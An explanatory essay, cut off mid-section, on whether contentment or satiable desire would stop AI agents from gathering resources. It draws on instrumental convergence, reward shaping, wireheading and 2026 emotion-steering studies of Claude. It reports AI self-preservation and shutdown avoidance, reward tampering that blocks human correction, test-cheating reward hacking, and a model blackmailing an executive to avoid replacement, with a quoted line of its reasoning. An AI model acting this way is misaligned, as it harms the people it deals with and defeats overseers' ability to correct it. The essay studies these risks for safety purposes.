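# Contentment, Fulfilment, Satiability and Weak Desire in AI Agents

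## Four ways an AI agent can be satisfied

An AI agent is a computer system that has goals and some picture of the world, and takes the actions it expects to serve those goals best. Many current agents are built around a language model. A user states an objective, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out. People have long worried that more capable agents will gather far more money, computing capacity and control than their owners intended, because these help with nearly any goal. Whether a satisfied agent would stop gathering them, as satisfied people often do, depends on which of at least four meanings of "satisfied" applies.

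An AI agent might manage a company's warehouse, where it orders stock, books trucks, rents shelf space and pays for computing time from the company's account. If the building next door came up for lease, the agent could use it to hold twice as much stock, but other firms on the street could use the space too. Would a satisfied version of this agent leave the building alone?

Here are the four things "satisfied" might mean:

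- *Contentment* is a pleasant or calm state of the agent, whatever the agent wants. For a system that may feel nothing at all, the word covers the functional counterpart, an internal state that does the work calm or pleasure does in a person.
- *Fulfilment* is a match between the agent's current preferences and the world as it now stands. This is satisfaction in the strict sense, the sense in which a preference (rather than a person) can be satisfied.
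- *Satiable preferences* are preferences that some attainable outcome meets completely, so that more adds nothing. With *insatiable* preferences more always counts as better, even if each addition counts for less than the one before.
- A *weak desire* is one that small costs or other considerations outweigh.

Contentment describes the agent's own condition. Fulfilment describes a fit between agent and world, and a fire in the warehouse can end it within the hour without changing anything the agent prefers. Satiability and weakness both belong to the preferences themselves: satiability concerns whether they run out, weakness concerns how much they count against everything else. (To say that a program "wants" stock is shorthand. It means that the program regularly picks the actions it predicts will bring stock in.)

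Four versions of the warehouse agent show how far these properties can come apart.

*The cheerful stockpiler* is in good spirits, or in whatever internal state corresponds to good spirits. It counts every extra pallet as an improvement, no matter how many it already has, and will go to great lengths to get the next one, including leasing the building.

*The agent with a growing quota* wants to ship each day's orders, and every day brings more orders than the day before, without end. At six this evening, the last truck has left and the agent has everything it wants for today. It is in no particular mood. Tomorrow it will strongly want to ship more, so if it plans ahead at all, it has a reason to sign the lease tonight.

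*The miserable box-keeper* needs 100 boxes and has 60. It is in whatever state corresponds to distress, and it would give up a great deal to get the other 40, but a 101st box is worth nothing to it. It leases the building only if it has nowhere else to put those 40.

*The half-hearted expander*, like the stockpiler, always prefers more stock. It has far less than it would like and takes no pleasure in what it has. But its preference is so weak that a tedious form or a mild objection from the neighbours is enough to make it turn down the lease.

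| Version of the agent | Contentment | Fulfilment | Satiable preferences | Weak desire | Reason to lease the building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful stockpiler | Yes | No | No | No | Strong |
| Agent with a growing quota | No | Yes, until tomorrow | No | No | Strong, if it plans ahead |
| Miserable box-keeper | No | No | Yes | No | Only to house the missing 40 boxes |
| Half-hearted expander | No | No | No | Yes | Slight, and easily outweighed |

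Each version has exactly one of the four properties, so no single property guarantees any of the others. The one restriction on how they combine is that an agent cannot be fully fulfilled if it always prefers more stock *right now*, because no amount would satisfy that preference. The agent with the growing quota can be fulfilled today only because its wants renew overnight. The table also simplifies, because contentment and weakness come in degrees and a real agent could have several of the properties at once.

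### Goals and utility

An agent can have different kinds of reasons for taking the lease. The stockpiler values stock for its own sake, so stock is a *final goal*. It values the building only because buildings hold stock, so its reason to get the building is *instrumental*. Which goals are final depends on the agent. A different system might value buildings for their own sake and only tolerate the stock.

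Theorists usually give the agent a utility function to work out how strong an instrumental reason is. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes this as a function that assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 2* (2023), part of a first course in microeconomics, uses the numbers only to rank bundles of goods, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well. For choices under risk, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter.

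Suppose the warehouse agent assigns a utility of 0.6 to carrying on as it is. If it signs the lease, there is a 90 per cent chance of a smooth expansion, which it rates at 0.8, and a 10 per cent chance that the deal collapses and it loses the deposit, which it rates at 0.3. The *expected utility* of signing is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. This is higher than 0.6, so an agent that maximises expected utility signs. Utility doesn't measure feelings, so the box-keeper may be as miserable as before even when it has 100 boxes and its utility is at its highest possible value.

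Omohundro expects an AI agent to choose this way because inconsistent preferences would make it waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever ending up better off by their own standards. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws. The argument is weaker than it looks, because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will*, an agent that never expects to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its incoherent beliefs loses little by keeping them. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adopts expected-utility maximisation as a working assumption but says he doubts the arguments that any sufficiently optimised agent must fit it. Much of the assumption's appeal is that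 it allows an agent to prefer any outcomes, so it covers both the stockpiler and the box-keeper.

### Why resources serve almost any goal

The case for expecting AI agents to gather resources goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and that acquiring resources is one of these. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he reasoned that because most goals take physical and computational resources, and more resources usually allow better outcomes, a system that maximises expected utility will acquire subgoals about resources, whatever it was built to do.

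His example is a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good opponents. The robot needs computing power to run its search, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. Since nothing in its utility function counts against theft, it might break into computers or rob banks to get these resources, even if it bears no one ill will.

Bostrom developed the idea into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because reaching them raises an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He also addressed the objection that, because much human accumulation is about status, mates and influence, a superintelligent machine with no social rivals might settle for modest resources, enough to run its own mind and perhaps a virtual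 world.

Bostrom thinks this expectation is unfounded for two reasons. First, with mature technology, an agent can use matter and energy for almost any project, including faster thinking, backup copies and stronger defences. Second, acquiring more resources becomes much easier. Once a machine can build a probe that travels to other star systems and copies itself there, a single successful launch is enough to gain a very large territory, so expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of little value to the agent. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build computers that plan the planet's affairs and defences that guard it.

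He adds limits that popular versions of the argument tend to leave out. Acquiring more resources may use up more than it gains if an agent has no easy way to expand, and there may be nothing left to acquire if its rivals have already taken everything.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016), gives a simpler underlying argument before its proofs. Having a resource only adds to the things an agent can do, so it never hurts, and it helps whenever the best available plan needs it. An agent will therefore take resources offered at no lasting cost unless its utility function supplies a specific reason not to. That condition matters in the warehouse, because leases cost money. Many later writers frame the matter in terms of *power*, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, of which money and computing capacity are two sources. Tarsney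 concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may predict less than its defenders hope, and he notes that the philosophers Gallow and Thorstad have recently questioned whether anyone has supported it well.

Contentment does not affect this reasoning, because no step depends on how the agent feels. Bostrom objects even to the word "drive", because it suggests a felt urge. Most adults file a tax return for instrumental reasons, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Fulfilment concerns the present, while much of the use of a resource lies in the future. Satiable preferences challenge the premise that more resources usually allow better outcomes, since for the box-keeper they stop doing so at 100 boxes. Bostrom replies that such an agent may want to keep recounting the boxes to be sure. An agent with weak desire hardly values the gain from expanding, so a small drawback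 will stop it, but Bostrom describes these drawbacks shrinking, which makes expansion more likely.

### Frankfurt on being content

In people, the four properties often occur together, so one word can usually cover them all. After a good dinner, a person who says "I'm satisfied" feels good, has what they wanted, had a desire that eating could end, and has lost interest in eating more. When someone says that a manager is "satisfied with current stock levels", listeners infer the rest from what they know of people. An AI agent may have any one of the properties without the others, so listeners who interpret the same sentence about an agent in this way may draw conclusions about its behaviour that do not follow.

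The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew some of these distinctions for humans in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987). He argued that what matters morally about money is whether each person has enough, rather than whether everyone has the same amount. On his account, a person has enough when they are content with what they have, or could reasonably be content with it. Being content means having no active interest in getting more, so a contented person can still accept that a larger income might make their life better.

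Frankfurt generalised the idea in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), in answer to a puzzle about desire. He had proposed that persons, unlike simpler creatures, have desires about their own desires. A smoker, for example, may want not to want to smoke. Bas Peeters explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (2016) that critics asked whether, if a desire needs a second desire to endorse it, the second needs a third, and so on without end. Frankfurt later replied that the series stops when the person is satisfied. He defined satisfaction as a state of the whole mind that consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition", and an absence doesn't need a further desire to endorse it.

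This definition concerns motivation, so a person could meet it while feeling delighted, feeling nothing much, or being too exhausted for any alternative to appeal. Peeters objects that satisfaction in this sense is too weak to explain what makes someone a person, since Frankfurt otherwise treats persons as active in shaping their own wills. That may well be right about persons, but in the warehouse example, having no inclination to change things is what would keep the agent out of the building next door.

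So Frankfurt's "content" person is not an example of contentment as defined above. The nearest of the four properties is weak desire, at the limit where the desire for more has no force left. A person can be in this state and still judge that more would be better. This combination is hard to reproduce in an agent that maximises expected utility, because an outcome's utility both measures how good the outcome is and determines what the agent does. If having a second building rates even slightly higher and has no downside, the agent takes it. A designer who wanted Frankfurt's kind of indifference would have to add other considerations that outweigh the gain, or build an agent that chooses by another rule, such as satisficing, which accepts any option above a set threshold.

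### Satiation in economics

Economists have precise terms for whether preferences can be satiated. KC Border (2019), in *Technical Results on Regular Preferences and Demand*, defines a *satiation point* as an option that the consumer ranks at least as high as every other option. Preferences are *nonsatiated* if no such point exists, so that for every option there is a better one. They are *locally nonsatiated* if, for every option, there is a better one within any distance, however small.

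A consumer with locally nonsatiated preferences who picks the best affordable bundle spends the entire budget. This resembles, on a small scale, the worry about AI agents. Border proves the result by contradiction. If the chosen bundle left some money over, every bundle sufficiently close to it would be affordable too. By local nonsatiation, one of those nearby bundles would be better, so the chosen bundle would not be the best.

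Textbooks often assume something stronger. The MIT lecture lists non-satiation, meaning that more of a good is always better, among its three basic assumptions about consumers. It also introduces diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit adds less than the last. The two are compatible because utility can keep rising ever more slowly without reaching a maximum, and preferences like that are still insatiable.

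The box-keeper violates the textbook assumption that some nearby option is always better. If it cares only about boxes, every quantity of 100 or more is a satiation point, and Border's proof does not apply there. The agent may still spend the rest of its budget, because it is indifferent between spending the money and keeping it. Something other than its preference for boxes has to determine which it does.

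A satiation point also has to be within reach to affect what an agent does. If the box-keeper has a target of a billion boxes but a budget for only a thousand, it will spend the whole budget, just as the stockpiler would. This is why the definition of satiable preferences requires an *attainable* outcome.

Most agents want more than one thing. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to their book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, gives the example of a diver whose equipment fails. The diver will fight to reach the surface but, once there, will not start stockpiling canisters of oxygen. The same diver may also want to make the world better, and that preference has no obvious end. The diver's preferences as a whole are therefore insatiable, even though the need for oxygen can be fully met.

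## Feeling content and wanting more at the same time

Pleasure and pursuit depend on partly separate systems in the brain. Neuroscientists have stopped animals from pursuing food while leaving their pleasure in it intact, and have also increased pursuit without increasing pleasure. The cheerful stockpiler is therefore less contrived than it may look, even though good spirits and restless acquisition seem to conflict in people.

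### Liking and wanting in rats and mice

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, drugs and sex. The psychologist Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that he and his colleagues shared this view, and assumed that liking a thing and wanting it necessarily went together. Addiction was hard to reconcile with this theory. Repeated drug use can make dopamine systems more sensitive, and as *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024) points out, if dopamine produced pleasure, addicts should then enjoy each dose more and need less of the drug.

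The usual measures infer an animal's pleasure from how much it eats or how hard it works for food, so they cannot separate enjoying food from wanting it. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) used facial reactions instead. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically at sugar water and gape at bitter quinine, much as human infants do. An experimenter can drip the liquid straight into a rat's mouth through a tube, so the reaction does not depend on whether the rat would have gone looking for sugar.

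They injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine-carrying nerve fibres, and gave 10 others the same injection without the toxin. Most of the poisoned rats stopped eating, and the experimenters kept them alive by putting liquid food directly into their stomachs. The results come from the 12 that ate nothing voluntarily throughout the tests. On average, these rats had lost 90 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74 per cent in the nucleus accumbens, the two brain regions at issue. Three had lost more than 99 per cent in both.

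These rats ignored food right in front of them, but they made as many pleasure reactions to sugar water as the healthy rats did, and they made more to a strong solution than to a weak one. The eight rats with the heaviest losses in the neostriatum averaged 5.9 reactions, compared with 3.3 for the healthy group, but this difference disappeared among the three most depleted rats.

Berridge and Robinson also tested whether the rats' faces were more than reflexes. A rat still makes these faces after a surgeon has cut its forebrain off from its brainstem, but it cannot learn to dislike a taste. Three times, they gave eight of the poisoned rats and seven healthy ones a pleasant new flavour, followed by an injection that made them ill. Both groups switched from tongue movements to gapes by the same amount, so the rats without dopamine could still like a flavour and learn to dislike it.

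Peciña and colleagues (2003) found the reverse pattern in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*. They compared 12 ordinary mice with 12 whose dopamine levels were about 70 per cent higher because of a mutation. The mutants ate 21 per cent more. In a runway with a piece of sweet cereal at the far end, they paused 1.3 times per trial, compared with 15.2 for the ordinary mice, and turned back 2.5 times, compared with 12.5. They ran no faster once they were moving, so stronger legs do not explain the result. But the mutants showed no more pleasure reactions to sugar water than the ordinary mice did, and they showed fewer to the sweetest solution. The ordinary mice caught up in the runway after about twelve sessions, so quicker learning may account for part of the difference there.

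*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) accepts these findings but treats them as departures from the norm. In an animal with a normally working brain, wanting follows how rewarding a thing is, and most splits between the two appear only when a drug, an electrode or a disease interferes with dopamine. This caution is fair for animals and explains why people find the cheerful stockpiler odd, but it is less reassuring about machines. An AI agent did not inherit this arrangement, so its good states will be tied to its pursuits only if design or training happens to tie them.

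### Adding a constant to every reward

Reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI agents, makes the argument more exact. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. It looks for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that brings the highest total reward. Most versions also use a *discount factor*, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if two steps later. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, discounting keeps the total finite even if the task never ends and generally encourages an agent to reach its goals sooner.

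Suppose the stockpiler's owner wants it to be more content, and adds 10 to its reward at every step, whatever it does. Over an endless run the extra rewards come to

10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100.

Every policy gains exactly this much. If leasing the building next door was worth 60 and staying put was worth 50, they are now worth 160 and 150. The agent receives far more reward than before, but it still signs the lease because leasing is still worth 10 more than staying. The same is true when outcomes are uncertain, because the average result of each policy also goes up by 100.

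In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) use this fact to argue that happiness cannot simply be reward. If it were, adding the constant would sharply raise or lower an agent's happiness, even though the agent could not detect any essential difference between the old problem and the new one. Multiplying every reward by a positive number also leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

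A theorem that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 goes further. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates it, a designer can assign any bounded number Φ to each state of the world and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor, without changing which policies are best. When the terms are summed over a run, each state's number comes in once with a plus and once with a minus, and they cancel. Only the number for the starting state is left, and the agent's choices cannot affect that. The flat bonus of 10 is the special case in which Φ is −100 everywhere, since 0.9 × (−100) + 100 = 10. The theorem also covers bonuses that vary. A designer could make the agent's rewards higher on entering a full warehouse and lower on leaving it, and the best policy would stay the same.

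All this concerns which policy is best, but a learning agent still has to find that policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns that the equivalence may fail for learning rules that depend on the absolute size of the values. For example, an agent might start by estimating every action at zero and always take the one with the highest estimate. With the bonus, the first action it tries soon looks much better than anything untried, so it may never try the rest. Daswani and Leike describe an agent stuck in a similar way. It can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or accept a single loss of 1 to reach a place that gives a reward of 2 at every later step. Moving is better, but an agent whose first estimate of the move is slightly too low never makes it. Generous rewards could therefore keep an agent in a modest routine for a while, but only because it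 doesn't know about the better options. The effect disappears once the agent explores a little or is told about them.

A more important exception arises when the agent can affect how long its task lasts. In an *episodic* task, the run ends when the agent reaches a final state, and it collects nothing after that. The bonus stops too, so a longer run collects more of it. Take a robot that unloads a truck and receives −1 at every step until the truck is empty. It can finish in 5 steps or dawdle for 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

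| Plan | Reward of −1 per step | After adding 10 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Finish in 5 steps | −4.1 | 36.9 |
| Finish in 20 steps | −8.8 | 79.1 |

Adding the bonus makes the robot dawdle instead of hurry. This is consistent with the theorem, which needs an extra condition in tasks that end. Setting Φ to 0 in every final state would be enough, but a flat bonus sets Φ to −100 in every state, including final ones. A constant penalty has the opposite effect, and a large enough one makes an agent want to finish as soon as it can, even if it finishes badly.

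Someone who raises an agent's rewards to make it placid could therefore give it a reason to prolong its operation, avoid shutdown, and gather whatever keeps it running. This can also happen without anyone deliberately adding a bonus. Developers often have a program learn its reward from people's preferences between pieces of behaviour. Knox and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that such data can leave a constant in the reward undetermined, and that in tasks of varying length its arbitrary value can determine whether the agent tries to end the task. One remedy they give is to treat a finished task as continuing for ever with a reward of 0 and to include those empty steps in the learning, which helps determine the constant.

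### Happiness as a gap between results and expectations

High reward is one candidate for the functional counterpart of a good feeling. Daswani and Leike call it pleasure, and define happiness separately, as the gap between what an agent gets and what it expected. They leave aside whether the agent consciously feels anything. At each step,

happiness = r + γV(after) − V(before),

where r is the reward the agent has just received and V is its own estimate of the discounted reward still to come, before and after the step. Researchers know this quantity as the *temporal difference error*, and many learning programs use it to correct their estimates.

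Suppose the warehouse agent expects a reward of 10 at every step forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 100. Today it gets 12 and still expects 100 from tomorrow on, so its happiness is 12 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = 2. If it gets 12 but learns that its main supplier is closing and lowers its estimate of future reward to 80, its happiness is 12 + 0.9 × 80 − 100 = −16. Daswani and Leike give the example of a passenger who receives a free drink just as the captain announces that the engines have failed. The passenger is not happy, even though the drink is better than nothing.

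They prove that if an agent knows its world, its average happiness is zero, whatever policy it follows. Good and bad luck still raise and lower its happiness, but they cancel out. Suppose the warehouse agent knows it will get 12 per step with the second building and 10 without it. Once its expectations have settled, it will be no happier on average with the building than without, because its happiness is a by-product of how well it predicts. It leases the building anyway, since it chooses by total reward.

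An agent might try to pursue happiness in this sense instead. If it adds up its happiness over a whole run, discounted as before, the estimates in the middle cancel as they did in the theorem, leaving its total reward minus its first estimate of that total. So as long as it can't tamper with its estimates, pursuing happiness and pursuing reward lead to the same actions, and it still signs the lease. Daswani and Leike note that an agent that can tamper with its estimates could set them so low that every result is a pleasant surprise. Such estimates are useless for deciding what to do, and Daswani and Leike say that an agent which explicitly maximises its own happiness is no longer a reinforcement learner.

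It is uncertain how well the definition fits human happiness. Daswani and Leike tested it on data from a smartphone game in which 18,420 people chose between sure payments and gambles and regularly rated their happiness. Predictions from a model based on the definition had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, but a model based on reward alone reached 0.59. Daswani and Leike call the comparison inconclusive, because the expected reward in the game was close to zero and the two models made similar predictions. The definition is also in some tension with the rat findings, because neuroscientists link the temporal difference error to dopamine, yet rats with almost no dopamine went on enjoying sugar. Daswani and Leike could reply that enjoying sugar is pleasure, which they equate with reward and distinguish from happiness. Which account is right matters little for the warehouse agent,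 since neither high reward nor a run of pleasant surprises removes its reason to sign.

### An agent that aims at its own pleasure

In these examples, the agent reaches the good state while pursuing something else. An agent could also have its own good state as its final goal, and it might then do what is usually called *wireheading*. The term comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected to eat to keep activating a wire that ran to the pleasure centres of their brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as manipulating the measurement of reward, as distinct from exploiting a reward that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a scanner at the gate sets the warehouse agent's reward by counting pallets. Driving the same pallet in and out all day would exploit a badly chosen measure, while getting into the scanner's software and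 changing the count to a million would be wireheading.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an idealised, highly capable agent would do if it had a "delusion box", a device that lets it change its own inputs in any way. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, summarises their argument that a reward-seeking agent would use the box. With the box, it can receive the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while in the real world it averages less than 1. Hibbard adds that their arguments, though formal in style, are not complete proofs.

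Such an agent still has a reason to act after its reward *per step* has reached a ceiling. Like the robot with the truck, it can gain more by making the run longer. Ring and Orseau found that under reasonable circumstances the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose sole task is to survive, which means preserving the integrity of its own code.

How much the agent gains from preventing a shutdown depends on how patient it is. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 at every step, with a 1 per cent chance each time that someone switches it off for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, an uninterrupted run is worth 10 and the risky one about 9.2, so the agent would give up a modest amount of reward for safety. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values are 100 and about 50. Removing the small risk would then roughly double the agent's expected reward, which could make guards, spare hardware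 and an independent power supply worth acquiring. Although this agent has no interest in pallets, it might want the building next door to house a backup generator.

It would also have a reason to keep people away from the controls. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues (2019) imagine an agent that is supposed to learn from people whether to gather rocks or diamonds. It finds that it can get more reward by rewriting its reward function and preventing anyone from correcting it. Everitt and colleagues see no principled reason why a future system designed to maximise reward could not discover such tricks, since people can easily see how they would increase reward.

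The argument applies only to agents that value the reward or the feeling itself. A program trained with rewards can end up caring about pallets instead, or have no such definite goal. Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that seeks knowledge. Hibbard reports their argument that it would not consistently choose the box, which makes sense because invented inputs teach it nothing. There is also a little evidence from a current language model. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) put the model into a positive internal state, ended that state, and then gave the model a tool to restore it. The model used the tool at the first opportunity in 13.5 per cent of conversations, against 10 per cent when they had not first induced the state, a difference that could easily be chance. It did regularly switch off a negative state they had imposed.

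### Easing off after good progress

The psychologist Charles Carver, partly with Michael Scheier, developed a serious opposing theory, in which good feelings do reduce effort. According to the theory, people have an implicit standard for how fast they should progress toward each goal. When progress is slower than that standard, they feel bad and try harder. When it is faster, they feel good and ease off, which frees time and attention for something else.

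*Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit* (Fulford, Johnson, Carver and colleagues, 2010) tested this on 24 people, half of whom had bipolar disorder in remission. Each person chose three goals, such as spending two hours a day on a work project. Three times a day for 21 days, they rated their effort, their progress and the progress they expected next on scales from 0 to 4. Effort then fell by about a third of a point for each point by which progress beat expectations, and rose by about a quarter of a point for each point by which progress fell short.

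The study was small and relied on self-reports. Part of the effect may also be statistical, because people who work unusually hard in the morning make unusually good progress, and their afternoon is likely to be more ordinary whatever they feel. Fulford and colleagues also measured how progress compared with expectations, not how people felt about it. They cite three studies by Louro and colleagues that did look at feelings and found that when people were already close to a goal, positive feelings led them to put less effort into it and more into another.

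Good feelings can also increase effort. A summary of research on college students for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes students easing off after they felt good about their progress, but also notes that positive emotions often lead to more effort, as when a student who feels good about a subject studies it more. Carver's theory concerns feelings about progress toward a particular goal, so a generally good mood may well not have the effect it predicts.

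The results for the bipolar group suggest that easing off is a separate part of the mechanism. Both groups beat their expectations by an average of 0.31 points, but for each point of unexpected progress, effort then fell by only 0.19 in the bipolar group, compared with 0.50 in the comparison group.

A designer could put a brake of this kind into an AI agent. The warehouse agent might have a standard for how quickly its stock ought to grow, and put less effort into growth whenever it was ahead. This might keep it out of the building next door, but in Carver's theory the spare effort goes to other goals, so an agent that also wanted faster trucks might drop the lease and bid for a garage instead. If the standard followed the agent's expectations, one month's fast growth would become the next month's normal growth and the brake would keep releasing, for the same reason that Daswani and Leike's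 well-informed agent averages zero happiness. An agent that wanted as much stock as possible and could rewrite its own code would have a reason to remove the brake, because easing off would leave it with less stock. The designer could make the brake more lasting by fixing the standard at a set amount, say 100 boxes, and making the agent stop there, but that limit would stop the agent whether it was content or miserable.

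## Experiments on calm, desperation and functional wellbeing in language models

Since April 2026, researchers have published several experiments that push a language model toward something like calm, desperation or bliss and record what it does next. In some of them, the calmer model cheated or blackmailed less often. An agent could behave better when calm and still want things just as much, so these results don't show that contentment weakens an agent's reasons to acquire things.

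Less panic changes how an agent acquires resources, but it doesn't weaken the incentive to acquire them. Suppose a delivery will reach the warehouse in an hour, the agent has nowhere to put it, and it could forge the neighbour's signature on a lease for the building next door. A calm agent might not do this because, unlike a panicking one, it thinks of ringing the driver to ask for a day's delay. It still wants the space and will sign an honest lease in the morning. If extra space had become worth less to the agent, it would turn down the honest lease too, because it would have less to gain from the space.

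### Emotion patterns inside a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation. In these experiments, a *vector* is a particular pattern in those numbers. Researchers can measure how strongly the pattern is present and add more of it while the model runs, which they call *steering*.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for activation patterns associated with emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character feels that emotion. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations from the fiftieth token (a word or piece of a word) onward, by which point the emotion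 should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions to isolate what was distinctive about each one, and removed patterns that also vary in emotionally neutral text.

The resulting vectors respond to what a text means. When a user reports taking a painkiller and only the number of milligrams increases, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose becomes dangerous. The main axis along which the vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

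Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect the model's preferences. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They then converted the answers into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

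They then steered the model while it read half of the activities, and let it read the other half without steering. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's Elo score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its matches would win about 77 per cent of them after a gain of 212, and about 15 per cent after a loss of 303. Across the 35 vectors they tried, those that had correlated most strongly with preference also changed it the most.

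Bliss therefore made the model want an activity more. The researchers added it at the words describing that activity, so it affected how the model saw that option rather than its situation in general. This result suggests that the warehouse agent would be keener to sign if someone added bliss while it was reading about the building next door.

The model may not have a general mood that anyone could raise. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that persistent neural activity encodes an emotional state for the assistant character. The emotion vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the current passage, so they track a sad character while Claude is writing a sad story and may return to tracking Claude's own reactions afterwards. The model could still keep track of a mood by attending to earlier text. But researchers maintain "calm" in these experiments by steering, and it may have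 little in common with contentment that an agent carries from one task to the next.

### Blackmail and cheating under pressure

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's summary of the study, describes steering in more dangerous situations, including a test in which the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that the company will soon replace it with another AI system, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does so. Steering the early version toward "desperate" raised the rate to 72 per cent, according to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), and steering it toward "calm"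 lowered the rate.

The pattern was similar for *reward hacking*, which means passing a test by exploiting a flaw in it. The model had to write programs to requirements it could not meet without cheating. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt and less active once the model passed the tests by cheating. Steering with this vector raised the rate of cheating from 5 to 70 per cent, according to Jhaveri and colleagues, and steering toward "calm" lowered it. Under "desperate" steering, the model's written reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical, so its tone did not reliably indicate its state.

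Other results in the study count against the idea that a model in a better mood is safer. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?* that steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the pleasantness of the state can't be what matters. Steering toward "loving" made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users and agree with them. Making the model less nervous, which Anthropic compares to removing its hesitation, increased blackmail.

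Jhaveri and colleagues argue that if the model blackmailed only to preserve itself, the blackmail rate should depend on its goals and its understanding of the situation, and that steering changed neither. This would favour panic as the explanation. However, nobody measured how much the model cared about being replaced before and after steering, and steering may have made it care more. With its "calm" vector turned down, the model wrote "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL.", and an agent that regards replacement as death has more reason to prevent it.

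Another experiment they cite gives stronger support. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) steered models along a "pain" vector. Models that had chosen to harm the user in at most 4 per cent of trials then did so in 25 to 75 per cent, even when the harmful option offered them nothing. A "fear" vector of the same size did not have this effect. Since the models had nothing to gain in those trials, a greater appetite for gain can't explain the harm. So a bad internal state can make a model behave badly without making it value resources more, and relieving that state could make the model safer without making it value them less.

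The Anthropic experiments are also limited as evidence about acquisition because, in both, the model has a definite problem to solve and nothing more to gain once it has avoided replacement or passed the tests. It is like the miserable box-keeper, who needs 40 more boxes. Calming the box-keeper might stop it stealing them, but that would tell us little about the cheerful stockpiler, who already has plenty and wants more. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of the study, argues that the vectors alter what Claude writes without reorganising its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. If that is right, steering toward calm may not affect the part of the system that would have to change.

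### How euphoric inputs affect later choices

*AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measured *functional wellbeing* in 56 models, meaning behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being known to have welfare. The paper does not claim that the models are conscious.

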